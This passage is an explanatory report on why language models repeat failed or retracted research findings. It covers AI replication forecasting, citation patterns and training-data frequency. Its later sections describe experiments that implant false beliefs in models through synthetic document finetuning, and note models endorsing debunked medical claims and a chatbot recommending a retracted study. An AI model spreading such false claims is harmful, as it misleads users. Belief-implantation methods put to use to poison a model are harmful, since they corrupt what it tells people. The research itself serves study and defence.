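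GPT-4's average forecasts correlated at 0.89 with the actual effects, compared with 0.87 for the average forecasts of 119 researchers and 0.07 for GPT-3.5. Lippert and colleagues note that these high correlations come largely from differences between the six traits. A forecaster could get most of the correlation just by knowing that anger makes people seem less warm and more out of control.

The anger study was also partly a replication. Earlier research had found that anger raises a man's status and lowers a woman's, but the new study didn't reliably find this gender bias. The researchers had expected the bias to appear, yet their forecasts still had a correlation of 0.87 with the results. GPT-4's correlation of 0.89 therefore doesn't show that it predicted the failed replication.

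Newer models can forecast effect sizes across a wide range of subjects. Vivalt gave six models the plans for economics studies, nearly all randomised experiments, and compared their forecasts with 1,459 results from 36 papers. For the newest model, GPT-6 Astra, she could use only papers released since May 2026, which left 862 results from 21 papers. Half of its forecasts were within 0.053 standard deviations of the reported effect. Its mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for always predicting zero and 0.035 for predicting the average effect in the other papers.

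This is strong evidence that models can predict results they haven't read. But Vivalt compared them with simple rules, not with human forecasters, and her studies were new experiments, not replications. Forecasting a replication also requires deciding how much to discount the original result, which publication bias has probably inflated. A model that doesn't discount published effects could do well on Vivalt's questions and still make overly optimistic predictions about replications.

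### Forecasting replications

Human forecasters predict replication outcomes reasonably well. SCORE, the large replication programme, collected forecasts through group discussions and markets in which people traded on the outcomes. The Center for Open Science gives success rates of 76% for the discussions and 78% for the markets, each by its best-performing measure. SCORE also built three AI systems to make these predictions. According to *Innovations In Machine Assessment Of Replicability*, they matched the spread of human judgments modestly well but failed to separate claims that replicated from claims that didn't. Their developers had designed them to predict what experts would think, and a system can match experts' general level of confidence without identifying which claims are weak.

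Center for Open Science then ran a public competition in three rounds. Teams received training data from earlier replications and gave each new claim a probability of replicating. The organisers scored them with the Brier score, the average over all claims of

(forecast − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the claim replicated and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 0.8 costs 0.04 if the claim replicates and 0.64 if it fails. Answering 0.5 every time gives a score of 0.25, so a useful method has to score lower than that. Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* compares the rounds:

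| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claims scored | 132 | 130 | 41 |
| Teams that beat 0.25 | 0 of 10 | 15 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| Claims that replicated | 52% | 55% | 46% |
| Gap in replication rate between top-rated and bottom-rated fifths | 4 points | 45 points | 32 points |

In round 3, 61% of the claims with the highest forecasts replicated, compared with 29% of those with the lowest. The difference is useful for choosing which studies to repeat, but too small to settle whether any one finding is sound. Many forecasts were also too confident. Every team beat the baseline in round 2, but the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results* noted that claims that failed to replicate still received scores that were too high.

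The drop in round 3 may be due to a change in the source of the claims. The earlier claims came from SCORE, while the round 3 claims came from a separate project on health behaviour with a lower replication rate. Teams that had learned to expect about 55% of claims to replicate would have been too optimistic. Round 3 also had only 41 claims, so chance could explain part of the drop. The comparison uses each team's best entry, picked after the results were known, which makes performance in every round look somewhat better than it was.

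The typical entry was still well behind the human forecasters. *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, a paper on the first two rounds, reports a median accuracy of 51% in round 1 and 63% in round 2. It also reports that the best round 2 models matched or beat earlier attempts at the same claims, depending on the comparison. The competition was open to other automated methods as well as language models, so its results don't show how a chatbot would answer if asked whether a finding would replicate. Nobody appears to have published a test of the leading 2026 models on a large set of replications completed after the models' training ended.

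### Answering as a simulated participant

Researchers can also give a model the materials of an experiment and ask it to respond as a participant would. They repeat this hundreds of times under each condition and analyse the answers as if they came from people. If the simulated participants show no effect, that might be a sign the finding won't replicate.

Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, tested this on 14 studies from Many Labs 2, a 2018 multi-site replication project. Nine had replicated and five had failed. The team collected 1,000 responses per setup from GPT-4o and three small open models, at several settings of temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary. In most setups, the models rarely reproduced the effects that had failed to replicate with people.

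*Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?* (Cui, Li and Zhou, 2024) used language models to simulate 156 experiments from psychology and management journals. Where the original study had reported no significant main effect, GPT-4 produced a significant one in 67.8% of cases, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 79.5% and DeepSeek V3 in 82.8%.

Much of the conflict comes from how the two teams handled answers that didn't vary. If every simulated participant gives the same answer, the standard deviation is zero and researchers can't calculate an effect size. Saynova and colleagues counted these cases as failed replications, while Cui and colleagues excluded them (under 3% of their simulations). Counting them as failures makes the models look better at identifying findings that don't replicate. At the lowest temperature, Mistral gave no usable effect size for nine of the 14 studies, including four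 of the five that had failed to replicate with people. It reproduced none of the failed effects, mostly because its answers were too uniform to analyse. It also missed seven of the nine effects that had replicated.

When answers vary only slightly, the standard deviation is tiny, so even a small difference between groups gives a very large effect size (d). Saynova and colleagues got values as high as 21.6, while no effect in Many Labs 2 exceeded 2.0. Cui and colleagues found that GPT-4's answers had standard deviations 45% smaller than people's, and differences between conditions 147% larger. Both differences make a significant result more likely.

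The two studies also addressed different questions. Saynova and colleagues started with positive findings and required the simulated effect to go in the original direction, whereas Cui and colleagues started with null results and counted a significant effect in either direction. Cui and colleagues also reworded the materials for 35% of their studies, in part because the models had missed what the experiment was varying. The rewording may have made an effect more likely by drawing attention to the difference between conditions, although replication rates were similar without it.

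At a temperature of 1.0, which Cui and colleagues also used for GPT-4, the two papers' results are much closer. In Saynova and colleagues' test, GPT-4o reproduced five original effects, three of which had failed to replicate with people. Counting effects in either direction, it produced significant results for four of the five failed studies, or 80%. Five studies are too few for a reliable rate, but this result looks much closer to Cui and colleagues' than either paper's abstract suggests.

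Saynova and colleagues' headline score is also less impressive than it looks. They used F1, which combines two measures: precision, the share of effects found by the model that had also replicated with people, and recall, the share of replicated effects that the model found. Mistral scored 0.77 at a temperature of 1.0. Predicting that all 14 studies would replicate gives a precision of 9/14 and a recall of 1:

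F1 = 2 × (0.64 × 1) / (0.64 + 1) ≈ 0.78

Cui and colleagues suggest that models might be detecting real effects that noise hid in the human data. Some of the original null results probably did come from samples that were too small, but only larger studies with people could show how many. Even so, a significant simulated effect is only weak evidence that the original result was significant. From their figures, GPT-4 found a significant effect in about 85% of cases where the original study had one and 68% where it didn't, so a significant simulation raises the chance of a significant original result only from 73% to 78%.

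Simulations are better at ranking effects than at deciding whether an effect exists. *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* used GPT-4 to simulate 70 survey experiments with 469 effects. The simulated effects correlated strongly with the real ones, including in studies made public after the model's training data ended. They were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts, but consistently too large. A simulation could rank effects correctly and still show an effect where none exists.

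Simulated behaviour also doesn't show what a model would tell a user about a finding. One of the failed effects that GPT-4o reproduced came from a 2001 study in which people were more likely to prefer a film star's kiss to $50 when the chance of getting either was only 1%. GPT-4o could answer like those participants and still say, when asked, that the effect failed to replicate, or it could answer differently from them and say that the effect did replicate.

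Simulation isn't a suitable test for many of the best-known failed findings. Cui and colleagues left out experiments that relied on priming, physical measurements or observed behaviour, so their study doesn't cover elderly priming or the hormone claims about power posing. Simulation is also poorly suited to testing ego depletion, because a model playing a tired participant can only draw on what people have written about being tired.

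## Are original claims cited more often than their refutations?

When a model repeats a failed finding, the usual explanation is that its training corpus contains the original claim many more times than the refutation. Researchers can check part of this without a model by counting how often later papers cite each one. For the few findings where someone has done this, the original usually has many more citations. The stronger and more popular claim that papers that fail to replicate attract more citations than papers that hold up is doubtful, at least in psychology.

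Citation counts are only a rough guide to how often a claim appears in training text. A passing reference in a list of twelve counts as much as a page of discussion, and most online writing about willpower or posture cites nothing. The counts also don't show whether models repeat the original claims more often than the refutations.

### Do failed papers attract more citations than sound ones?

The popular claim comes from *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021). The study compared Google Scholar citations up to the end of 2019 for 80 papers from three replication projects: 41 in psychology, 18 in economics and 21 from the journals *Nature* and *Science*. The papers that had failed to replicate had 153 more citations on average, or about 16 more per year. Some of the press misreported this difference as a ratio. Horizons' *Non-replicable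 work is gaining more citations* said that researchers cited the failed papers "over 150 times more often".

The estimate is imprecise. The standard error reported by Serra-Garcia and Gneezy implies a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 27 citations for the yearly gap. Citation counts are also uneven. According to *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* (2020), nearly 40% of psychology articles get five citations or fewer in their first three years and only 1.3% get more than 50, so a few highly cited papers can change an average substantially. The gap was largest for *Nature* and *Science*, where only eight papers had failed to replicate. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy acknowledge that the gap is small and not statistically significant in the psychology project alone.

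Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that editors and reviewers accept weaker evidence when a result is interesting, and that interesting results then attract citations. This fits another of their findings. Before the replications, experts had traded on which studies would succeed, and the papers they rated least likely to replicate had more citations. But Serra-Garcia and Gneezy couldn't test the explanation because they had no data on the papers that journals rejected.

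Larger samples mostly show no relationship between how often a paper is cited and whether it replicates. Dougherty and Horne (2022), in *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators*, found that citation counts weakly and inconsistently predicted three measures of research quality, one of which was based on 190 replication attempts. Wu, Yang and Uzzi (2023), in *A discipline-wide investigation of the replicability of Psychology papers*, found that a paper's citations were unrelated to its chance of replicating. According to Big Think, their sample was just over 14,000 papers published in six leading psychology journals between 2000 and 2019.

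Nobody repeated most of those 14,000 studies, however. Wu and colleagues instead trained a program to estimate from a paper's text how likely it was to replicate, and compared the estimates with citations. The result makes a large gap unlikely, but errors in the estimates would tend to hide a weak relationship, so there could still be a small gap like the one in the psychology project.

A failed paper could mislead a model even if it has only an ordinary number of citations, as long as almost nobody cites the refutation.

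### How far ahead is the original?

Hardwicke, Szűcs and colleagues (2021), in *Citation Patterns Following a Strongly Contradictory Replication Result*, chose well-known psychology findings that large multi-site replications had contradicted. One was ego depletion. Another was facial feedback, the idea that people find cartoons funnier while holding a pen between their teeth, which forces something like a smile. Their counts run to the end of 2019:

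| | Original, total citations | Replication, total citations | Original, citations in 2019 | Replication, average per year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ego depletion (1998; replication 2016) | 1,974 | 258 | 199 | about 74 |
| Facial feedback (1988; replication 2016) | 708 | 80 | 41 | about 25 |

Each original has about eight or nine times as many total citations as its replication. Most of that lead is due to age, as the ego depletion paper had an 18-year head start. The last two columns compare recent citation rates, with the replication's average calculated from its month of publication. By this measure, the lead shrinks to less than three to one for ego depletion and less than two to one for facial feedback. The recent rate is a better measure of what psychologists currently think, but the total may matter more for a training corpus, which still contains the old articles.

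For two other findings, the replication was cited more often than the original. One finding was that a glimpse of the American flag shifts people's political views, and the other was that reminders of money make people more favourable to free markets. The original studies had 54 and 57 citations, while the multi-site project that contradicted both had 316. But that project tested 13 findings, and most of its citations concern replication in general. Only 15 of the papers that cited it also cited the flag study, and only 12 also cited the money study. Even for ego depletion, only 136 of the 258 papers that cited the replication also cited the 1998 original.

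The pattern is similar for oxytocin, a hormone that a famous 2005 paper linked to trust. A post on Andrew Gelman's blog (2018) reported 377 citations of the original since 2017. A critical review from 2015, which concluded that the evidence did not support the link, had 101 citations since publication. The original was therefore cited at least 3.7 times as often as the review from 2017 on, when both were available.

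In economics the imbalance may be worse. Ankel-Peters and Fiala, in *Is Economics Self-Correcting?*, studied replications that the *American Economic Review* published as comments on its own articles between 2010 and 2020. Other researchers barely cited the comments, even those that identified substantive problems. Ankel-Peters and Fiala also surveyed the original authors and the replicators, who often disagreed about whether the original contribution still stood. Some researchers may therefore leave out a refutation because they disagree with it.

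Comparing one original with one replication probably understates the imbalance for a popular finding. The 2010 meta-analysis of ego depletion pooled 198 tests from published experiments, and most of those articles state the theory in their opening paragraphs. There are far fewer refutations, although they are individually longer and better known.

### Do citations fall after a failure?

Citations to psychology papers fall a little after a failed replication, but nobody has shown clearly that the failure causes the drop. The largest study, *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* (Clark, Connor and Isch, 2023), followed 228 papers that had failed to replicate and modelled how each one's citations would normally rise and fall with age. After the failure, the papers received an estimated 20.8 citations a year instead of the expected 24.1, a drop of 14%. The drop grew with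 time.

Clark and colleagues compared each paper's citations only with its own earlier citations. This avoids comparing famous papers with obscure ones, but they had no comparison group of papers that replicated successfully. If psychologists in the 2010s were losing interest in small, surprising experiments, citations would have dropped for both groups. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy found some evidence of this. After the replications were published, yearly citations fell below the earlier trend by 9.0 for the failed papers and by 7.8 for the successful ones, and the difference between the two drops was not significant. Part of each drop may be ordinary ageing, because their model assumes that citations grow in a straight line.

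Studies with a comparison group found that failed replications had smaller effects on citations, or none. Von Hippel (2022), in *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?*, analysed 98 articles from 2008 whose replications came out in 2015. Failed replications reduced citations by 5% to 9% relative to successful ones, which was not significantly different from zero. Schafmeister (2021), in *The Effect of Replications on Citation Patterns*, used 95 replications from the same project and found little evidence that citations adjusted to the results.

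Coupé and Reed (2022), in *Do Negative Replications Affect Citations?*, made the most careful comparison. They started with 204 economics papers, 111 of which had a replication that refuted them, and about 112,000 unreplicated papers as possible matches. They matched papers on citations in each year rather than on the total. If a paper had received 2, 5 and 8 citations in the three years before its replication, a paper with 2, 6 and 7 was a closer match than one with 1, 4 and 10, although all three had 15 in total. The papers with negative replications lost no citations relative to their matches.

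| Study | Field | Compared with | Change after failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues | Psychology | The same papers' earlier trend | 14% fall |
| Von Hippel | Psychology | Papers that replicated | 5% to 9% fall, not significant |
| Schafmeister | Psychology | Papers that replicated | Little evidence of change |
| Serra-Garcia and Gneezy | Three projects | Papers that replicated | No significant change in the gap |
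| Coupé and Reed | Economics | Unreplicated papers with similar histories | No evidence of a fall |

These results conflict less than they seem to. Clark and colleagues estimate that reliably detecting the immediate drop takes about 100 failed papers. Von Hippel and Schafmeister must each have had fewer, since their samples also included successes. A fall of between 5% and 14% would fit all of the psychology studies. Three of the five share data from the same 2015 project, so they don't independently confirm one another. Even at the largest estimate, a failed paper keeps 86% of the citations it would otherwise have had.

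Citation trends vary between findings. In Hardwicke and colleagues' data, yearly citations of the facial feedback paper fell from 56 in 2015 to 41 in 2019, while citations of other articles from the same journal and year kept rising. Yearly citations of the ego depletion paper rose from 191 to 199.

### Do later papers mention the failure?

Citation counts include both papers that rely on a finding and papers that criticise it, so Serra-Garcia and Gneezy collected about 2,460 papers that cited a study after it had failed to replicate. They could classify 83% of them. Only 12% acknowledged the failure, including those that only called the evidence mixed. The share was 15% for *Nature* and *Science*, 12% for psychology and 9% for economics.

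Other estimates run from under 3% to over 88%, largely because the studies counted different things. Von Hippel's is the lowest, with fewer than 3% of the articles that cited an original study also citing the replication attempt. But the 2015 project reported about 100 replications in a single article, so someone citing one of the original studies could easily have been unaware that the project had covered it.

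Hardwicke and colleagues looked at replications that each had a finding's name in the title or had become famous for it. The share of papers citing the original study that also cited the replication was mostly higher for these. For facial feedback, it rose from 13% to 41% by 2019. For ego depletion, it stayed at about a fifth (20% in 2017 and 18% in 2019). It was above 88% for a 2014 study with only 36 citations, whose procedure the 2016 ego depletion replication had borrowed. Most people who cited that study were probably specialists who knew the replication well.

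The researchers also read how the citing papers described the original findings. Before the replication, 79% of citations to the 1998 ego depletion paper supported the effect, and afterwards 77% did. Unfavourable citations did not exceed 7% in any year. For facial feedback, favourable citations fell from 88% to 78%, and unfavourable ones rose from none to 7%.

Citing the original favourably can be reasonable if the writer addresses the replication. Sixty papers cited both studies and still favoured the original. Of these, 31 gave a reason, usually that the replication had used a different method or missed a condition that the effect depends on. Only three of the 45 articles containing a defence of the original study had one of its authors among their writers.

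A rough calculation shows how few citing papers would mention a failed replication at these rates. Suppose a paper receives 24 citations a year for ten years, then fails to replicate and receives 21 a year for another five. If 12% of the later citing papers acknowledge the failure, that is about 13 of 345, or under 4%. Even if all of the later ones acknowledged it, the share would be only about 30%, because the 240 earlier papers would remain unchanged.

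### Citations of retracted papers

A retraction reduces citations far more than a failed replication does. Coupé and Reed cite two studies, from 2012 and 2015, that compared retracted biomedical papers with similar unretracted ones. Yearly citations fell by 65% in one and 69% in the other. The notice on a retracted paper's page probably explains part of the difference, but retraction is also a more serious judgment than a failed replication, and is often for misconduct.

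Articles that cite a paper after its retraction rarely mention the retraction. Tzu-Kun Hsiao and Jodi Schneider checked 13,252 passages in biomedical articles that cited a retracted paper after its retraction and reported in 2021 that 5.4% acknowledged it. That share is lower than the 12% for failed replications, even though a retraction is much less open to dispute. One likely reason is that authors who learn of a retraction usually drop the reference, so most of those who still cite the paper don't know it was retracted.

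Brian Wansink's retracted soy-label study, which ChatGPT recommended in October 2026, shows how hard citation counts are to interpret. McIntosh and Agrawal report that 19 of its 94 citations (20%) came after the retraction in April 2017, or about two a year over nine and a half years. They don't give the journal's reason for the retraction, which matters because Wansink's retractions involved duplicated text as well as problems with data.

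For the retracted 2015 paper on the immune protein TIGIT, only 60 of the 529 citations (11%) came after the retraction. This share is lower than the soy study's mainly because the journal retracted the TIGIT paper only in July 2024. The paper is still gaining more than 25 citations a year, about half its earlier rate. Thornhill's finding that a third of citations to retracted papers came after retraction also depends on how long ago the journals retracted them, as well as on how careless later authors were. Some of the earliest citations after a retraction come from manuscripts that were already with a publisher.

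The other 469 citations of the TIGIT paper came before the retraction, so they could not have mentioned it. Citing the paper carefully from now on would not remove them.

### Textbooks, news and Wikipedia

Language models also learn from text that has no reference list, and the evidence there is thinner. Textbooks lag behind the journals. Christopher Ferguson, Jeffrey Brown and Amanda Torres surveyed 24 leading introductory psychology textbooks in a study published in 2018 and found numerous factual errors. Some books repeated popular legends as true, and many didn't tell students that researchers disputed a topic. The survey's topics included the Mozart effect. A textbook probably influences later text more than most journal articles do, because students, teachers and the writers of revision websites restate it in their own words without citing anything.

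News coverage seems to favour findings that are less likely to replicate. Wu and colleagues used a program to estimate whether papers would replicate, and papers with more media attention got lower estimates. The obvious explanation is that journalists look for surprising results, which are less often true. But the program based its estimates on the papers' wording. If it had learned to give lower scores to the kind of writing that also appeals to journalists, the same link would appear even if those findings don't fail more often. The program did estimate a lower replication rate for social psychology (37%) than for personality research (55%), which agrees in direction with actual replication projects.

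Timing adds to the imbalance. News outlets report a finding when the paper comes out, but they cover a replication years later only if the finding was famous. In a 2022 study, Hao Peng, Daniel Romero and Emőke-Ágnes Horvát tracked mentions of retracted papers across news sites, social media and reference sites such as Wikipedia. The retracted papers drew more attention after publication than comparable papers did. By the time of the retraction, people had largely stopped discussing the result and were mostly discussing the retraction. The corrections that a scandal produces therefore appear in separate articles, while the articles that spread the claim usually stay online unchanged.

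Wikipedia differs from both because its editors can rewrite old pages. Its articles on ego depletion and power posing discuss the failed replications. A program called RetractionBot also adds a warning to references when a journal has withdrawn the paper, although a human editor still has to change the sentence that relies on it. Wikipedia is therefore probably more accurate than the journals on the famous cases. A passing mention of a little-known failed study gets corrected only if an editor notices it.

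### The null result gap

Chauhan has tried to put a single number on how far the literature as a whole leans towards positive claims. The null result gap is

gap = share of published hypotheses presented as successful − share of published hypotheses that hold up

Chauhan estimates that the psychology literature presents 92% of hypotheses as successful when 36% should be, a gap of 56 percentage points. The corresponding gaps are 60 points for drug discovery and 35 for cancer biology. Chauhan describes all three as rough estimates meant to show the order of magnitude.

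The 0.92 has no source, but it is plausible. SCORE's team estimated that 89.6% of reported results in the social and behavioural sciences were significant, and in the 2015 psychology project 97% of the original experiments had reported a significant result. The 0.36 is the weaker number. It is the success rate from that one project, which covered 100 studies. SCORE's newer and larger set of replications had a success rate of 49.3% by paper, and putting its figures into the formula gives

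0.896 − 0.493 ≈ 0.40

SCORE also covers fields outside psychology, so it isn't a direct replacement. But its success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8% depending on the criterion, which would put the gap between 0.15 and 0.61. The formula also treats a hypothesis as false whenever a replication fails, although some replications miss real effects.

Chauhan then multiplies the gap by factors of 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2 for the bias that an automated research system might add when it finds papers, summarises them and judges its own ideas. The result is 1.22, which Chauhan calls an index rather than a probability because a difference between two shares can't exceed 1. The factors are assumptions loosely based on research into related biases, so the index adds little information beyond the gap itself.

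A more basic problem is that the gap counts each hypothesis once, as either successful or not. The literature on ego depletion contains hundreds of positive articles, several large null results and a positive replication from 2025, and the definition doesn't specify how to score such a hypothesis. The gap also doesn't depend on how often anyone repeats a claim. Two fields could both have a gap of 0.56 even if researchers cited every refutation in one and none in the other.

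## Does the frequency of claims in training text explain what models say?

Frequency partly explains what models say. Models recall facts better when those facts appear often in their training text, and they endorse some false claims that most of the relevant documents support. But frequency alone doesn't explain why a model answers two questions about the same finding differently, or why it can learn a claim from documents that call the claim false. Nobody appears to have counted how often claims for and against ego depletion, power posing or any other failed psychology finding appear in a training corpus.

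### How frequencies could produce the error

Suppose a training corpus contains 1,000 passages about a finding that failed to replicate, and 70 of them express doubt. Under the simplest version of the frequency explanation, a model would express doubt about the finding 7% of the time, whatever the question.

But a model predicts each token from the text before it, so it matters where the 70 doubting passages are. Say that 80 of the 1,000 passages discuss replication, and 60 of those express doubt. The other 10 doubting passages are among the remaining 920, which describe the study or give advice based on it. A model that followed these frequencies would express doubt at very different rates:

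asked about replication: 60/80 = 75%

asked what the study showed: 10/920 ≈ 1%

Training favours this second kind of model because it predicts the text better. If a model makes one prediction per passage, doubt or no doubt, then always giving doubt a probability of 7% produces an average loss of about 0.25 on these passages. Using 75% in one context and 1% in the other reduces the loss to about 0.10. A chatbot that always gave its most likely answer would express doubt every time someone asked about replication and never otherwise.

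The example also predicts which corrections would help. Adding 60 doubting passages to the corpus has a different effect depending on where they go:

| Training text | Doubt when asked about replication | Doubt when asked what the study showed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original 1,000 passages | 75% | 1% |
| Plus 60 in discussions of replication | 86% | 1% |
| Plus 60 in ordinary descriptions and advice | 75% | 7% |

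Another large replication project, and the commentary on it, would mostly add training text that discusses whether findings replicate. It would do little to improve a model's answer to someone who asks for interview tips.

Real models don't fit this description exactly. They carry information from one context to another, and further training by their developers can teach them to add caveats where people seldom write them.

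### Why citations are a poor count of passages

Original papers usually have far more citations than their refutations, but citation counts can't provide real numbers for this example because journal articles are only part of a training corpus. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) describes an open corpus of three trillion tokens that mixes scientific papers with web pages, code, public-domain books, social media and encyclopedias.

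Developers also change the balance when they process the text, which doesn't affect citation counts. *OLMo* (2024), which presents a family of open models trained on Dolma, describes filtering the text by language, quality and content, then removing duplicates and setting the mix of sources. Removing duplicates could reduce fifty copies of a news story about power posing to one. A quality filter could drop a forum thread in which people argue about it. Giving encyclopedias more weight would boost Wikipedia's account of the failed replications.

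The best evidence that counting citations misses the important text comes from medicine. In *Diagnosing our datasets*, Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025) found that most of the text in Dolma supporting disputed medical claims came from commercial health sites, personal blogs and news sites, and very little came from peer-reviewed research. Popular psychology may well be similar.

### What a count of an open corpus found

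Jia and colleagues also came closest to the count that the frequency explanation needs. They chose 12 disputed or debunked medical claims and searched Dolma and two other open corpora, C4 and RedPajama, for documents containing both of a claim's keywords, such as "vaccines" and "autism". For each claim they took up to 100 documents in which the keywords were within 200 characters of each other. GPT-4o sorted these into supporting, opposing and unclear, and the team scaled the results up to the whole corpus. These are some of the figures for Dolma:

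| Claim | Supporting share of documents that take a side | Estimated supporting documents |
|---|---:|---:|
| Magnet therapy helps arthritis | 66% | 330 |
| Fluoride causes cancer | 61% | 5,000 |
| Vaccines cause autism | 31% | 46,000 |
| Ivermectin works against COVID-19 | 30% | 27,000 |
| Vaccines contain microchips | 4% | 330 |

The magnet and microchip claims have the same number of supporting documents but very different shares. When Jia and colleagues asked directly whether there was evidence that vaccines contain microchips, every general model they tested denied it. But none of the three models with open training corpora denied that magnets help arthritis. This is what the frequency explanation predicts if the share matters and the raw number doesn't. The autism claim has the most supporting documents in the table, but the same figures imply roughly 100,000 documents opposing it.

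Across all 12 claims, the pattern is much weaker. The models' endorsement of a claim had a correlation of 0.28 with the share of documents supporting it and −0.20 with the number of supporting documents. With only 12 claims, a correlation needs to reach about 0.59 in either direction to be statistically significant, so neither figure is reliable. The magnet and microchip claims also differ in how believable they are, which could explain the models' answers even if frequency had no effect. The models were also small, and newer ones have long since surpassed them.

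The wording of the question had a clearer effect. Four general models supported the false claim in 10% of answers to questions of the form "Is there any evidence that X causes Y?" and in 31% of answers to "How does X cause Y?" For example, all four correctly answered that there was no reliable evidence for treating cancer with chelation, a therapy that removes metals from the blood. When asked how it treats cancer, one replied that doctors use it for that purpose, and two others hinted that it might work before mentioning the lack of evidence.

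The corpus was the same for both questions, so the overall share of supporting documents can't explain the difference, but the share among documents similar to each question might. People who write pages explaining how chelation treats cancer mostly believe that it does, just as most of the 920 ordinary passages in the invented example support the finding. But models would also behave this way if their later training had taught them to answer whatever question the user asks. Counting support separately in pages that resemble each question would help distinguish these explanations, and Jia and colleagues' method could be adapted to do this.

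### Does repetition make a fact easier to recall?

The link between frequency and recall is much better established for undisputed facts. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) followed an OLMo model through six stages of training. The more often a fact appeared in the training text, the more likely the model was to recall it, and each tenfold increase in mentions raised that likelihood by about the same amount. The link appeared early and grew stronger as training went on.

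Jia and colleagues found the same for medical abbreviations. The number of documents that used an abbreviation in its medical sense correlated at 0.56 to 0.72 with how often models expanded it correctly. Frequency would also explain why models name the journals of highly cited papers more often than those of uncited ones, and why different models recognise the same few famous retractions.

Model size also matters. In medical notes, "AMA" can mean "advanced maternal age", and Jia and colleagues estimated that about 840 documents used it that way. Meta's LLaMA models with 7 billion and 13 billion weights never got it right. The 33-billion version got it right 77% of the time and the 65-billion version 94%, with much the same training text. Larger models can learn from fewer examples, so a refutation that was too rare for a 2023 model to learn might be common enough for a 2026 one.

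Recalling a fact is also easier than choosing between two versions of it. No group of websites disputes what AMA stands for in a maternity ward, for example. A model could learn both the theory of ego depletion and its failed replications perfectly well, and these studies wouldn't show which one it would mention.

### When both versions are equally common

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) held frequency constant by training models on text in which each problem appeared twice, once with the correct answer and once with a corrupted one. A model that followed only frequency would give both answers equal probability. Models trained on contradictory text tend to prefer the correct answer. The proposed explanation is that correct answers follow a common rule, which is easier to learn than unrelated mistakes.

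That is unlikely to help much with failed findings, because the mistakes are related. Hundreds of articles on ego depletion apply the same simple idea to dieting, spending and exam revision, so a model can learn it as a rule. The paper's control experiment supports this. When the model could learn how the false answers were selected, the overall advantage of the truth became unreliable, although the correct answer still beat the false one in the text.

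*Truth as a Compression Artifact* also shows how easily a comparison of two answers can mislead. If half of the training text gives the correct answer and the other half is split among N different errors, a model that only follows frequencies gives these probabilities:

correct answer: 0.5

each error: 0.5 / N

If half the text on a question gives the correct answer and the other half is split evenly among ten errors, the correct answer is ten times as likely as any one error. For a failed finding, this effect could favour the wrong side. Suppose 50 passages say that willpower is like a muscle and 50 dispute it, but the disputing passages are split evenly among ten objections, each worded differently. The claim is then ten times as likely as any single objection, and a model that starts with the most likely phrase will start with the claim.

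### Training on documents that say they are false

The invented example counts every passage that expresses doubt as evidence against the finding. Experiments with deliberately false documents suggest that some of these passages may have the opposite effect.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used synthetic document finetuning. They had one model write thousands of news articles, textbook pages and other documents that treated a false claim as true, and then trained another model on them. One of the 24 claims was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when they actually use about 350°F. In the main experiments, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B trained on 40,000 such documents per claim, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages. Afterwards it usually gave the false temperature, used it in recipes and defended it against another model's objections.

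The team then put a warning at the top of every document. One version said the document was synthetic and someone had put it in the training data "to make them believe something false". A longer version also identified the false parts. The warnings weakened the model's acceptance of absurd claims, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law. They had little or no effect on its acceptance of more plausible claims, although the model easily recognised the warnings when asked whether the documents were trustworthy.

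The model also repeated the claim when answering questions with no warning attached. This is a problem for the simplest frequency mechanism as well as for warning labels, because a model that kept contexts strictly apart would learn that false claims follow such warnings without changing its other answers.

Much like these documents, a retracted paper with a stamp on its first page has a short warning followed by many pages that present the result as sound. If half of the 60 doubting passages in the invented example were stamped copies, and the model learned from them as if they had no stamp, doubt in discussions of replication would fall from 75% to 38%. A replication report is different because it argues against the finding throughout, and Slocum and colleagues didn't test text like that.

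The training was also unusually concentrated. It came after the model's main training and used about 20 million tokens on one claim, whereas passages about a real finding are scattered through trillions of tokens. The model typically began to accept a claim after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, though absurd claims needed more. How plausible a claim was to the original model predicted much of the result. Most failed psychology findings sound reasonable, so models would probably accept them more easily than absurd claims.

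One kind of warning did keep the model from carrying the claims over into normal conversation. The training examples were chats, and an instruction told the model that the claims were false but that it must pretend to believe them. Slocum and colleagues think that the model learned the claims as part of a role. Hardly any text about failed findings comes with such an instruction.

The apparent authority of a source made little difference in this training. The team rewrote the documents to cite well-known people and institutions, invented ones, or none, and each version instilled the claims about equally well. Replacing technical language with everyday language made the training somewhat less effective on certain tests. If ordinary training works the same way, the size of a replication by 36 laboratories adds little to its influence on a model, which depends instead on how many people write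 about it.

Sources do affect models' answers when the text is in the prompt. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open-weights models conflicting information from invented sources. The models preferred information from governments and newspapers to information from individuals and social media, but repeating the less credible source's information was enough to reverse this preference. A chatbot that searches the web and finds five blog posts praising power poses and one critical review could therefore repeat the blogs' claims, even if it would have preferred the review to any single blog post.

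Models may also be harder to argue out of claims they learned in training than claims in their prompt. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), models trained to accept whatever facts their prompt listed abandoned those facts more readily under pressure than models trained directly on the false claims. The comparison isn't quite even, because the direct training used 10,000 documents per claim and the other method only 200 to 500.

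### Can a handful of documents be enough?

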